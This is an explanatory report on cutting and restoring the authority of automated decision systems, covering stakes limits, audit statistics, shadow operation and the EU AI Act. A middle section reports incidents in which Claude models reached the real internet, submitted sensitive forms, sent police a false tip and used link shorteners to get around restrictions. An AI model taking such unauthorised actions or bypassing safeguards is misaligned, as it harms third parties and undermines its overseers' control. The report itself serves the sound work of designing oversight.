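| Access frequency limits | Cap the number of requests per hour | Cap the number of claims per day |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filter dangerous outputs, or let the model answer questions but not carry out tasks | Let the software recommend but not send letters |
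| Use case restrictions | Ban high-stakes uses, or disconnect web browsing | Lower the stakes limit, or disconnect the payment system |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model | Give every claim to clerks |

A company can combine these restrictions and have some take effect automatically, which makes sense if a failure spreads faster than people can meet to discuss it. O'Brien and colleagues describe an imaginary company that raises its limit on requests per hour and then learns that people are using its model for political sabotage and theft of trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for nearly everyone but exempts customers such as emergency services. Several months later, after identifying the culprits and adding safeguards, it raises the limit again.

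A cap on volume gives people time to catch a fault before it affects many cases. If the housing software may settle only 20 claims a day, a fault that appears on Monday has affected at most 100 applicants by Friday evening. California can likewise limit how many driverless vehicles a company operates. Restricting the housing software to office hours has a similar purpose, since someone is then available to stop it. Neither limit makes individual decisions more accurate, and applicants above the cap have to wait for a clerk.

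Cutting permissions and tools limits the actions a system can take to reach a result. This is particularly useful for AI agents, which may take hundreds of small actions during one task. Each kind of action, such as opening a web page or submitting a form, can have its own level on the five-step scale.

By 2026, developers were using several of these cuts. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing models to selected partners first, slowing some releases and pausing some training, but not stopping altogether.

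On 23 July 2026 Anthropic began reviewing records of its cybersecurity tests, found signs that its Claude models had reached the real internet, and stopped all such tests the same day. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, the company added a monitor before restarting the tests. The monitor blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic had also paused its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. Most resumed after several weeks, but some stayed paused until people could review them by hand.

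Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes more problems that the company found in October. Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and got around restrictions on data. The company judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* explains that the company still cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Some public tests moved offline, and others ended.

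The incidents also show why a partial restriction on tools can fail. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but nobody had thought to prohibit submitting forms. In other cases, models used link-shortening services to get around a limit on the length of web addresses they could open.

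Disconnecting the internet removes unforeseen dangers as well as known ones, but a test on a copied website reveals less about how a model will behave on a real one. Anthropic could accept this drawback fairly easily because no member of the public was waiting for the result of an evaluation. A benefits office that disconnected its software from the tax records would immediately need another way to check incomes.

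### Decisions in one direction only

An office can let its software approve claims but require a person to make every refusal. This protects applicants from being wrongly refused by the software, which is the mistake they fear most, and most of them still get a quick answer. Some health insurance laws already forbid refusals made by AI alone.

The office should count a decision as an approval only if it grants the full amount requested. If an applicant asks for €900 and the software grants €300, it has refused her €600. Approve-only authority also does nothing to stop the software from paying people who don't qualify.

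It creates a problem for the clerk too. When an €800 claim from a waged applicant reaches her, she knows that the software would have refused it, because otherwise the software would have paid it without her. She therefore can't form an independent view first, as step 4 requires. In the housing example, 1,200 small claims from waged applicants reach clerks because the software would have refused them. The office can fix the problem by also sending clerks 1,200 claims chosen at random from the 3,600 that the software would have approved. Clerks then can't infer the software's answer from the fact that a claim reached them, but the software settles only 2,400 claims alone.

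Favourable decisions are also harder to define when people compete. A daycare centre with one free place can't approve one child without refusing another.

### Meta's narrower filters

Meta combined several of these cuts. It announced in *How We Review Content* (2020) that automated systems would review more content first, across all types of violation, and would remove posts that were extremely likely to break the rules. Human reviewers would spend more time on appeals and on measuring the systems' quality.

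Meta cut its automated filters' authority to remove posts in January 2025. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, said the filters would concentrate on illegal and highly serious violations. For lesser ones, Meta would wait for someone to report a post, and the filters would need much higher confidence before removing anything. His colleague Joel Kaplan, quoted in EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, said the change was needed because the automated systems were making too many mistakes and censoring too much.

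The housing office sets a normal stakes limit, keeping its software on small claims and taking away the large ones. Meta did the opposite when it kept its filters on terrorism and child exploitation and withdrew them from minor offences. Both choices make sense because the worse mistake differs between cases. Wrongly leaving up a terrorist video does more damage than wrongly removing a harmless one, so Meta wants a fast system there even if it sometimes removes too much. For a mildly insulting post, a wrongful removal may be the worse mistake. An office that sets a stakes limit should say which error it is measuring.

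Meta's change also doesn't fit the definition of a reduction well, because only part of the filter's authority passed to people. Once the filter stopped looking for minor violations, people reviewed a post for them only after a user complained, and the post stayed online in the meantime. In the housing case, a clerk takes over any claim that is removed from the software.

EMARKETER reported that both mistaken takedowns and removals in general fell after the change. But researchers at the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, reported 253 Instagram accounts and posts that they considered hateful or extremist, and Instagram removed 19, according to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue*. In 20 cases, Instagram replied that it lacked the capacity to review the report. The league chose the items itself, and Meta had loosened its hate speech rules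 at the same time, so the low number of removals can't be attributed to reduced automation alone. Still, the 20 replies suggest that Meta made more decisions depend on user reports without enough people or systems to handle them.

Meta also gave AI a narrow permission to clear posts. According to EMARKETER, it used language models to take posts out of the review queue when it was confident they broke no rule, so that reviewers could concentrate on the others. This resembles approve-only authority, except that clearing a post can benefit its author while harming a person it threatens.

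The reduction did not last. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* describes a phased return to more automated enforcement, with testing at each step. Meta's newer systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, and made over 60% fewer mistakes. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that employees blame the new systems for wrongful removals, especially in languages other than English, and that layoffs have shrunk some moderation teams by half or more. Meta replied that the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average. The employees and Meta could both be right, since the systems could make fewer mistakes on average but more in some languages.

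### Matching the cut to the fault

If an office knows which cases a fault affects, taking those cases away from the system is usually the best cut. It protects everyone the fault would have harmed without affecting anyone else. But the office should first find out why the mistakes occurred in those cases. If the software misreads the accounts of self-employed applicants, removing their cases solves the problem. If it misreads all scanned documents, and the self-employed just send more of them, waged applicants with scanned payslips remain at risk, which is the same weakness Detroit's first policy had.

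An office often knows only that something is wrong. For example, complaints may have doubled with no obvious pattern. The office then can't tell which cases to take away from the system, so it has to limit how much damage the fault does before someone finds it. It can do this by restricting the system to lower-stakes cases and checking a larger sample of its decisions.

Suppose an auditor rechecks each of the software's decisions with probability *a* and always recognises a faulty one. On average, the software makes 1/*a* faulty decisions up to and including the first one she catches. If no decision can cause a loss greater than *L*, the average total loss from these faulty decisions is at most *L*/*a*.

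If the system can approve claims of up to €5,000 and an auditor checks one in fifty, it can approve at most 50 × €5,000, or €250,000, for each claim audited. If the office lowers the limit to €1,000 and audits one claim in ten, that maximum falls to 10 × €1,000, or €10,000. The auditor then reads 600 files a year instead of 180, and clerks take on the 3,000 claims between €1,000 and €5,000.

By the same arithmetic, a cap on volume can achieve less than it seems to. If the software handles half as many claims and the auditor still checks one in fifty, an average of 50 faulty decisions still occur before she finds one, although they take twice as long to occur. The cap reduces that number only if she keeps reading as many files as before, so that her share doubles to one in twenty-five. A real auditor will also miss some faults. If she recognises only half of them, the average number of faulty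 decisions doubles in every case.

Other faults need different remedies. If the software wrongly refuses people but rarely pays anyone who doesn't qualify, the office only needs to limit it to approvals. If an agent does sound analysis but takes reckless actions online, its operator can cut off its internet access and keep using it for analysis. If people treat the software's output as stronger evidence than it is, as Detroit's detectives did, the office has to change the rules on how they may use it.

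### Why not stop it?

A simpler view is that a faulty system should not decide anything until someone has fixed it. A partial cut relies on the organisation's account of where the fault lies, but the organisation failed to notice the fault and has an interest in finding that it is small. If Detroit had stopped using face recognition in 2019, the software would not have led police to Porcha Woodruff in 2023.

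Some critics still want Detroit to stop using facial recognition. Ramis Wadood, an ACLU lawyer quoted by BridgeDetroit, considers the city's rules among the best in the country but thinks the number of searches should be zero. Milwaukee's police and county sheriff had been using or exploring the technology but stopped after many residents opposed it, according to *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* (Morales and Gutierrez, 2026). Allowing searches for fewer crimes doesn't address objections to the technology itself.

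The Michigan State Police argue that a ban would force examiners to compare images by hand and make investigations slower and more expensive. That argument is weaker in Detroit, which ran nine searches last year and got one lead, although the lead may have mattered a great deal to one victim. Detectives also have other ways to investigate, so Detroit could probably stop the searches with little harm.

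Stopping a system entirely is right when it has no lawful basis. If SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection instrument, had been confined to fewer neighbourhoods, its intrusion there would still have been unlawful. Stopping is also right when nobody can set an upper bound on the harm a single mistake could do, because no limit on the stakes of the system's decisions would then be safe.

An organisation should also stop a system if it can't separate the faulty cases from the sound ones. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company whose model gives out dangerous information, including a method for making airborne rabies, because attackers have learned to defeat its filters. The company considers keeping the model available to a few trusted customers, but withdraws it from everyone because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

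Outside these situations, stopping the system can do more harm than a partial cut. Suppose the housing office can spare enough clerks to decide 100 claims a week, or 5,200 a year. That is exactly enough to handle the claims the software no longer decides once the €1,000 limit is in place and the self-employed are removed. If the office switches the software off instead, 4,800 claims are still waiting at the end of the year, and a new applicant can expect to wait 48 weeks. If the fault affects only the self-employed, the other applicants gain nothing from this delay.

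Withdrawing a system does more harm as more people come to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before other products relied on either. Withdrawing a widely used model could break customers' applications and, in some industries, lead to deaths. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to arrange fallbacks in advance, and they hope that having milder measures available will make companies quicker to act. Milder measures could also give a company an excuse not to stop a system when it should.

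Stopping can be dangerous for machines that move. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots, points out that a robot may be balancing or carrying a load when something goes wrong. It may need to put the load down first, or make whatever other transition is least risky for its task.

An office can often manage without a system for a short time even if it could not for long. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it saw the problem and brought them back in parts once it understood more. If the housing office switched its software off for two working days, about 70 claims would pile up, which its clerks could clear within a week. That small backlog would be worth accepting to give the office time to find out whether the fault affects anyone besides the self-employed.

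## What evidence should lower a system's authority, and what should raise it again?

An office usually learns that its software is failing from an audit, a run of successful appeals or a story in the local paper. Each of these signals has its own bias. Some stay low while the software makes mistakes, and others rise although the software hasn't changed. The office faces the same difficulty when it has to decide, after a calm period, whether to give the software its authority back.

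### Signals and their biases

| Signal | What makes it too low | What makes it too high |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate in audits | The checklist leaves out part of the decision | Auditors pick suspicious files instead of random ones |
| Reversals on appeal | People never appeal, or the mistake was in their favour | Appellants bring new evidence that the software never had |
| Overrides by staff | Staff approve answers without reading them | Staff override correct answers |
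| Gaps between groups | A group is too small for a gap to stand out from chance | One group's claims are harder to decide |
| Complaints | People don't know that anything went wrong | Press coverage prompts more people to complain |
| A single grave incident | Such incidents are so rare that years pass without one | Publicity makes one event look like a pattern |

The US Department of Veterans Affairs pays disability benefits to veterans and death benefits to their survivors, and its records show how large these biases can be. Since 2020 the department has used software to grant some survivors' claims automatically. The software can't refuse claims, and passes any it can't grant to staff. Auditors checked its work against a shorter checklist than the one for staff decisions. The shorter checklist covered whether the software had read the documents correctly and reached the right outcome,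 but left out much of what the law requires the decision letter to contain.

The department's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) then applied the full requirements in its *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026). It estimated that at least 8,000 of about 8,100 decisions from a single year had a legal or procedural defect, such as an incomplete list of the evidence, and that at least 2% had led to improper payments. The software's error rate was therefore around 2% or around 99%, depending on whether only improper payments or all defects counted as errors.

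Overrides are no easier to interpret, because the person may be wrong rather than the software. VA staff can override the warnings and calculations of the rules-based software they use to rate disabilities. According to VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026), they did so about 50,800 times in six months of 2024. About 5,200 of those overrides, roughly one in ten, were unwarranted. A trigger that counted overrides would have recorded the unwarranted ones as software errors. The department could have caught the pattern, but it had dropped override reviews from its quality teams' duties in 2020.

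A low number of corrections can be just as misleading. VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) concerns an employee in Philadelphia who approved decisions without the required reviews. Hennings's *Thousands of VA Disability Decisions Rubber-Stamped Without Review* (2026) puts the total at roughly 85,300 claims, about 19 times the national average. Weber and Taneja's system promotes AI agents partly on low correction rates, and they recommend adding periodic checks to the work to see whether reviewers are still paying attention.

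### The dispute over the veterans' figures

In December 2021 the VA introduced Automated Decision Support, a tool that collects a veteran's medical records, summarises them for the employee who decides the claim, and orders a medical exam if the evidence looks insufficient. Hogan (2026) reported in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* that employees blame the tool for mistakes that can delay or deny benefits.

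The investigation, which the Utah news outlet KSL also published, relies on the department's own counts. The department recorded more than 66,000 errors in gathering evidence for claims in fiscal year 2021 and more than 329,000 in fiscal year 2026. It counts such an error only if the veteran appeals, so the true number could be much higher. The department says there is no evidence that the tool is causing errors. It attributes the rise to the number of denials veterans took to higher-level review, which quadrupled between 2020 and 2026.

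That explains much of the rise. If the number of reviews had quadrupled from 2021 and reviewers had found errors at the same rate, the count would have gone from 66,000 to 264,000, which would account for about three quarters of the increase. But the share of decisions that reviewers sent back also rose, from 23% to 35%, and more reviews alone don't explain that.

The share is an imperfect measure too. In a higher-level review, a senior expert takes a fresh look at the same evidence and may find that the department failed to gather something, or may simply have a difference of opinion (VA OIG, 2024). The mix of people who appeal can also change. Similarly, about half of the claims made through another route, the supplemental claim, succeed. CCK Law, a firm that represents veterans, thinks this is largely because veterans can get a lawyer's help only after the first decision.

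The VA's claims backlog also shrank in the same years. NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* reports that it fell from more than 400,000 claims in March 2024 to around 70,000, and that employees and attorneys blame haste for the errors. At a hearing described in FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns*, a member of Congress pointed to the loss of 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025. The VA cites an audited accuracy of nearly 94%, its best in two years but below its target of 96%. The audit samples both approvals and denials, whereas appeals come from people unhappy with the result, so accuracy could improve among audited claims while getting worse among appealed ones.

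The annual counts don't separate human errors from automated ones, so they can't settle the matter. Individual files are more informative. VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) found that inaccurate summaries produced by the department's automation had led to wrong decisions on more than a quarter of the 60 high blood pressure claims in its sample. The sample is small and covers one condition in an early period, so it is little evidence of what caused the fivefold rise, but it makes the claim of "no evidence" hard to defend.

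Because the department extended the tool to different regional offices and medical conditions at different times, it could compare claims that went through the tool with similar claims from the same months that didn't. Until someone does this, the figures are a strong reason to audit the tool's summaries but give little support for any particular cut in its role.

### How often a sound system sets off the alarm

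A random audit avoids most of the biases of appeals and complaints, but its results still vary by chance. Suppose the heating-allowance office audits 200 decisions a week and reduces its software's authority whenever it finds 9 or more errors. The software normally gets 2% of claims wrong, so auditors find 4 errors in an average week. Even if the software gets no worse, they will find 9 or more in about one week in 50.

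The office runs the test 52 times a year, and each run has a 2% chance of a false alarm. The chance of getting through the year without one is 0.98 to the 52nd power, or about 35%. The office therefore has about a 65% chance of cutting the authority of normal software at least once a year.

If the true error rate rises to 5%, the weekly chance of an alarm is about 67%, and the average wait for one is a week and a half. If the rate rises only to 3%, the weekly chance is 15% and the average wait is nearly seven weeks. Raising the threshold to 11 errors would reduce the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 12%, but the office would then take about 25 weeks to notice a rise to 3%.

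Statistical grounds alone are not enough to choose between these thresholds. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness audits for clinical risk models, tried three alarm thresholds on the gap between patients on Medicaid or without insurance and patients with commercial insurance. The strictest produced no false alarms, but a worse model could score patients for longer before the alarm. The paper recommends no default and says the choice depends on weighing the clinical harm of delay against the work a false alarm creates.

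### Tests that accumulate evidence

The weekly rule ignores errors from earlier weeks, so three weeks with 8 errors each never trigger it, even though they are more worrying than one week with 9. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead. According to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), the method goes back to a 1954 paper by Page and is common in quality control.

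Let *X* be the number of errors in this week's audit. The office updates its total *S* by the rule

new *S* = max(0, old *S* + *X* − 6),

and raises an alarm when *S* reaches 6. The 6 it subtracts each week is a little more than the 4 errors it expects, so *S* usually falls back to zero. Three weeks with 8 errors take it to 2, 4 and then 6, which sets off the alarm.

| Rule | Average time to a false alarm | Average wait if errors rise to 3% | Average wait if errors rise to 5% |
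|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more errors in a week | 50 weeks | 7 weeks | 1.5 weeks |
| 11 or more errors in a week | About 400 weeks | 25 weeks | 2.4 weeks |
| CUSUM as above | About 420 weeks | 12 weeks | 2.1 weeks |

The CUSUM gives about as few false alarms as the threshold of 11, but it detects the small rise in half the time. It has little advantage for large rises, because any rule detects those quickly.

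Frequent checking also makes ordinary significance tests unreliable, because they assume that someone looks once at a sample of a size fixed in advance. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a standard test that should give a false alarm at most 10% of the time. The false alarm rate stayed within that limit when they looked once, but quickly passed it when they recalculated the test as new data came in.

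Their alternative is an anytime-valid test, whose limit on false alarms holds however often anyone checks the results. The test uses old cases to estimate the highest error rate the system could plausibly have had when it was working normally. As auditors check new cases, the test recalculates the lowest error rate the system could plausibly have now. It raises an alarm when the second figure exceeds the first by more than a tolerance the office chose beforehand, such as one percentage point. If the office sets the limit at 5%, the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%, even if the office checks the results every day for ten years.

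The test also does not respond to harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits and gave them to a neural network trained on clean ones. Only one distortion, shifting the digit's position, consistently harmed the network's performance, although it was arguably the mildest to a human eye. Similarly, a cold winter may change who applies for a heating allowance without making the software less accurate, and the office then has no reason to cut the software's authority.

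A long good record can slow this test down because, when conditions may change over time, the test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. Suppose the software has run for 100 weeks at 2% and then jumps to 5%. With a tolerance of one point, the average doesn't pass 3% until another 50 weeks have passed. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy: start a new test at every point in time and respond to the first one that gives an alarm. This method will eventually give a false alarm, and it guarantees the office only a minimum average time before that happens.

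### When checked cases are scarce

All these tests need cases with known right answers, and finding those answers takes an auditor's time. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried to supplement a small number of human checks with labels from a second AI model. At each step, a person labels one case and the second model labels 15 others. The method uses the human labels to estimate and correct for errors in the second model's labels, so its limit on false alarms holds even if the second model is poor.

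In one experiment, a monitored language model answered questions that became harder from step 200 onwards. Its average error passed the allowed level at step 280. Human labels alone produced an alarm at around step 530, and the combined method produced one at around step 500, or about 450 with a better labelling model. In another experiment, on images, a method that used no human labels never gave an alarm. The extra model helps, but even the combined method needed about 200 human checks after the error had passed the allowed level.

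Small groups make the shortage worse. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls for tests that first detect a change in performance and then identify which patients it affects. Each additional group adds another chance of a false alarm. If the heating-allowance office ran its 9-error rule separately on 20 groups, with 200 audits for each, it would get at least one false alarm in a third of weeks. It would also need 4,000 audits a week, far more than the number of claims it receives. In practice it would have to pick a few groups beforehand and pool their results over several months.

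### Automatic and discretionary triggers

An automatic trigger reduces a system's authority as soon as a measure crosses a set threshold, while a discretionary trigger leaves the choice to a person who has looked at the evidence. That person can consider things the measure leaves out, but can also do nothing. In April 2020, an analyst at the veterans' department reported that the automated death-benefit decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. The department closed the report the same month without taking action, and VA OIG found the same fault in decisions from 2023 and 2024.

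Automatic triggers avoid that kind of delay, but they respond only to what their designers anticipated. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* shows this in a simulation of 100 runs. Its rule gives an agent a readiness score and cuts the agent's authority at once if the score drops sharply in a single step. When the score collapsed suddenly, the agent had more authority than its score justified for less than one step of the 20-step bad period. A slower rule, which waited for three bad readings in a row, left it with too much authority for about ten steps. But when the same decline took 10 or 20 steps, no single drop was large enough to trigger the fast rule, so it did not cut authority in any of the 100 runs. The slower rule did, because it depended on how low the score was, not how fast it fell.

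The data are synthetic and no real agent took part, so the numbers won't carry over to an office. But the flaw follows from the rule itself, and an office could easily repeat it by reacting only to scandals and sudden jumps in complaints. The paper suggests combining both triggers but does not test this.

An alarm also doesn't show what caused it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses hospitals that use one AI system to judge another's work. It proposes using a CUSUM to track how often clinicians disagree with the judge, but notes that rising disagreement may come from a change in the judge, in the system it scores, or in the patients. An alarm should therefore start a review. Switching off the judge could be dangerous if it was blocking unsafe outputs, so the paper recommends that hospitals verify the fallback before they release the system.

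An automatic trigger suits a small cut in authority, but a larger cut needs a person's judgment because it may itself do harm. The heating-allowance office could let an alarm automatically lower the stakes limit from €600 to €300 and double the audit, then give a named manager five working days to confirm, extend or reverse the change. A false alarm would mean a week of extra work for the clerks. The office can expect one in most years under the 9-error rule, so it matters that the automatic step causes little disruption.

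Serious incidents should go straight to that manager, without waiting for a chart. One wrongful eviction is almost no evidence of how often the software fails, but the file may show how it happened. If the same thing could happen to the next applicant, the office doesn't need to know the failure rate before it acts.

### Why the way back should be harder

Suppose the office withdraws authority after any week with 9 or more errors and returns it after any week with fewer. While clerks decide the claims, auditors keep checking the software's answers. The software now has an unfixed fault that causes errors in 5% of cases. A third of weeks will still show fewer than 9 errors, so the office will return authority after about three weeks on average, withdraw it again after a week and a half, and repeat this about 11 times a year.

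A stricter rule for restoring authority prevents the swinging. Suppose the office requires four weeks in a row with no more than 5 errors. Software back at a 2% error rate passes after seven or eight weeks on average, and software still at 5% practically never does. The rule is weaker in between, since software at 3% passes after about 45 weeks. Engineers call the gap between two such thresholds hysteresis. For example, a thermostat that switches the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 avoids switching every few seconds.

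Shajari recommends hysteresis or a cooling-off period for AI agents, and says that demotion may reasonably be faster than promotion. The record of past demotions should be stored where the agent can't alter it, since the rule depends on that history. Even a careful return of authority can fail, as when Waymo let its robotaxis back on freeways and then restricted their freeway use a second time.

A strict rule can also test the wrong thing. Under Weber and Taneja's formula, an agent can move up only if people correct it less often than they did three review periods earlier. An agent that needed no corrections in that earlier period can't improve on zero, so the formula blocks it however well it does. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* describes a simulation that restored authority too easily. After the bad period, more than half of the steps back up came while the agent's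 trust score was still below 0.60, the level the researchers had chosen for comparison. The overall score combined trust with stability and risk, so lower risk could make up for low trust. If an agent loses authority because one measure got worse, that measure should recover before the agent moves back up, even if its overall score has improved.

Because of this asymmetry, clerks keep doing work that the repaired software could do, and applicants wait longer. The delay is also unjustified when the system never had a fault. If the review after an alarm finds nothing wrong, the office should restore authority immediately and apply the four-week rule only to confirmed faults.

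No run of clean audits is enough to restore a system that a court has found to have no legal basis.

### What a clean record supports

An office often wants to restore authority because nothing has gone wrong lately. How much this supports depends on the number of cases. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* correct decisions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one for which this chance is 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper limit is

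*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

With 300 error-free cases, the office can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. It needs 3,000 such cases to say with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. One error among 300 cases raises the upper limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

The rule assumes that the cases are a random sample, that auditors catch every error, and that the software stays the same. If auditors catch only half, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

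The office must also decide in advance which cases count. If it keeps auditing until it sees 300 clean cases in a row, it will eventually see them. Software with an error rate of 1.5% would produce such a run after about 6,100 audited cases on average, or 31 weeks at 200 a week, and the office would wrongly conclude that the rate was below 1%. An anytime-valid test avoids this because its guarantee doesn't depend on when the office stops auditing.

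A track record usually can't rule out rare disasters. If the housing office handles 10,000 claims a year and goes five years without a mistake that makes a family homeless, the upper limit on the rate of such mistakes is 3 in 50,000, so the record can't rule out one in every 20,000 decisions. For harm of this kind, the office has to rely on knowing what caused the earlier failure, on test cases built to provoke it again, and on keeping the system to low-stakes decisions.

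### Shadow operation

Reducing a system's authority also changes which cases its record contains. After the cuts to its authority, the housing office's software decides only small claims from applicants with a regular wage. The office took away larger claims and claims from self-employed applicants because it didn't trust the software with them, and a year without errors on the remaining claims would provide no evidence about how the software would handle the ones it lost.

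In shadow operation, the software processes cases that people decide, and the office records the software's answers without acting on them. The housing office has so far shown clerks the software's recommendation for claims between €1,000 and €5,000. For a fair comparison, it would have to hide the recommendation, at least for a random sample, because clerks who have seen an answer tend to agree with it. The office receives 3,000 such claims a year. If it shadowed all of them, collecting 300 cases would take about five weeks and collecting 3,000 would take a year.

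When a clerk and the software disagree, either could be wrong. Suppose clerks get 5% of claims wrong and the software gets 2% wrong, independently. They will disagree on about 7% of claims, and the clerk will be wrong in nearly three quarters of those. An office that treated every mismatch as a software error would never restore the software's authority. It needs a second person to settle mismatches without knowing which answer came from the software. It should also recheck some claims on which the clerk and the software agree, since both can misread a badly scanned payslip.

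Shadow operation works best when the system's decisions wouldn't change the cases it receives. Recorded answers can't show whether applicants would split large claims once they knew that software decided the small ones. A robotaxi is even harder to shadow, because once the human driver brakes where the software would have turned, what follows results from the human's choice. Shadowing also doesn't help if processing the data was itself wrongful, as with the Dutch fraud-detection instrument SyRI.

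Shadowing can also continue after authority returns. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) proposes this for AI agents that turn repeated tasks into fixed routines. The operator keeps running a sample of tasks in shadow, which uses up part of what the routine saves. If the shadow results keep diverging, the routine loses some or all of its tasks without anyone having to authorise it, but a person must authorise every promotion.

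Small live trials can then supply evidence that shadow operation cannot. Shajari argues that success in a sandbox, a closed test environment, may justify small, closely monitored and preferably reversible actions, but not an immediate return to full authority. The housing office could first raise its limit from €1,000 to €2,000 and delay letters by a few days so that an auditor can stop them.

### Staged autonomy in medicine

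*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes building a similar sequence into clinical AI from the start, with three levels. At the first, an AI assistant compares the output of a rule-based program with the patient's record and flags discrepancies, but takes no action. At the second, it suggests wording, highlights mismatches and proposes which cases to escalate, and people review its output. At the third, it may act directly in a few clearly defined uses under continued supervision. The system moves up a level only when evidence of safe and stable behaviour has accumulated.

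Even at the top level, the assistant has far less authority than a system that decides most cases alone. A good record at the first level doesn't show that the assistant is ready for the third, because noticing that a prescription conflicts with an allergy is a different task from choosing another drug. A hospital could partly fix this weakness through shadow operation, in which the assistant records what it would have done and the hospital compares this with what the doctor did.

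Zabolotnii and colleagues also argue that, because clinical errors vary so much in importance, people should concentrate their checking on findings where a mistake could seriously harm the patient. The cases counted toward a promotion should be chosen with the same care. A hospital that wants the assistant to answer questions about doses needs 300 clean cases about doses, because 300 clean appointment reminders support a limit of 1% only for appointment reminders.

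Few hospitals are likely to have such counts. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for monitoring them after release.

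## Who can order a reduction, and what does the law require?

An alarm on an audit chart reduces a system's authority only if someone has the power to act on it and is willing to. Four parties may have that power: the operator that uses the system, the vendor that built or sold it, a regulator, and a court.

| Who | What they can order | What holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Any cut, from a lower stakes limit to a full stop | It pays for the clerks, and the software may lack the right settings |
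| Vendor | A repair, a disabled feature, a withdrawal or a recall | It can't assign clerks, and its changes may affect every customer |
| Regulator | A correction, restriction, suspension or recall, depending on the statute | It often learns of a fault late |
| Court | A fresh decision on one case, or an end to an unlawful use | It acts only when someone sues |

A court order to decide a case again usually helps only the person who sued. If a court quashes one refusal of a heating allowance, the office has to reconsider that claim, but the software can go on refusing other people for the same reason. The claimants against SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection instrument, achieved more because they challenged the legislation behind it. A settlement can set more finely graded limits than a judge probably would. Detroit's settlement, for example, limits how police may use a face recognition match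 without banning searches.

### Why operators wait

The operator can reduce the system's authority soonest and most precisely, but it also has the strongest reasons to wait. Suppose the housing-grant office's software wrongly refuses 150 people a year, who lose an average of €2,000 each. If the office lowers the limit to €1,000 and stops the software from deciding claims by self-employed people, all 150 claims will reach a clerk, who will decide them correctly. But clerks will have 4,200 more claims to handle, which will cost €168,000 at €40 of staff time per claim, and the office must also pay out €300,000 in grants that it now keeps.

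If the office does nothing and one in ten of the 150 applicants wins an appeal, it pays €30,000. Waiting therefore saves the office €438,000 a year, while applicants lose €270,000 they were entitled to. The office has less incentive to wait when the software overpays, because the office then loses the money. Offices will therefore probably correct overpayments faster than wrongful refusals.

Reducing a system's authority also amounts to admitting a fault, which invites questions about how long the fault has existed and who approved the software. Detroit's police ended up auditing more than six years of arrests and warrants. A manager who expects a similar audit may prefer another month of monitoring, and can often defend the delay because some alarms are false.

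Vendors have their own reasons to delay, since a recall is public and may put off other customers. The vendor and operator can also each wait for the other to act, with the operator blaming the model and the vendor blaming the data the operator put into it. A legal duty to act can help prevent these delays, but only if it applies before the operator admits a problem.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides legal duties between vendors, which it calls providers, and operators, which it calls deployers. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits.

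Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it. An overseer must be able to disregard or reverse an output, choose not to use the system in a particular situation, and stop it in a safe state. These powers cover single cases and the whole system, but the article doesn't expressly require settings for partial reductions, such as a limit on the stakes of the cases the system decides or a way to exclude self-employed applicants. An office that wants such a setting should put it in the contract.

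Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Deployers must also monitor the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, if a deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.

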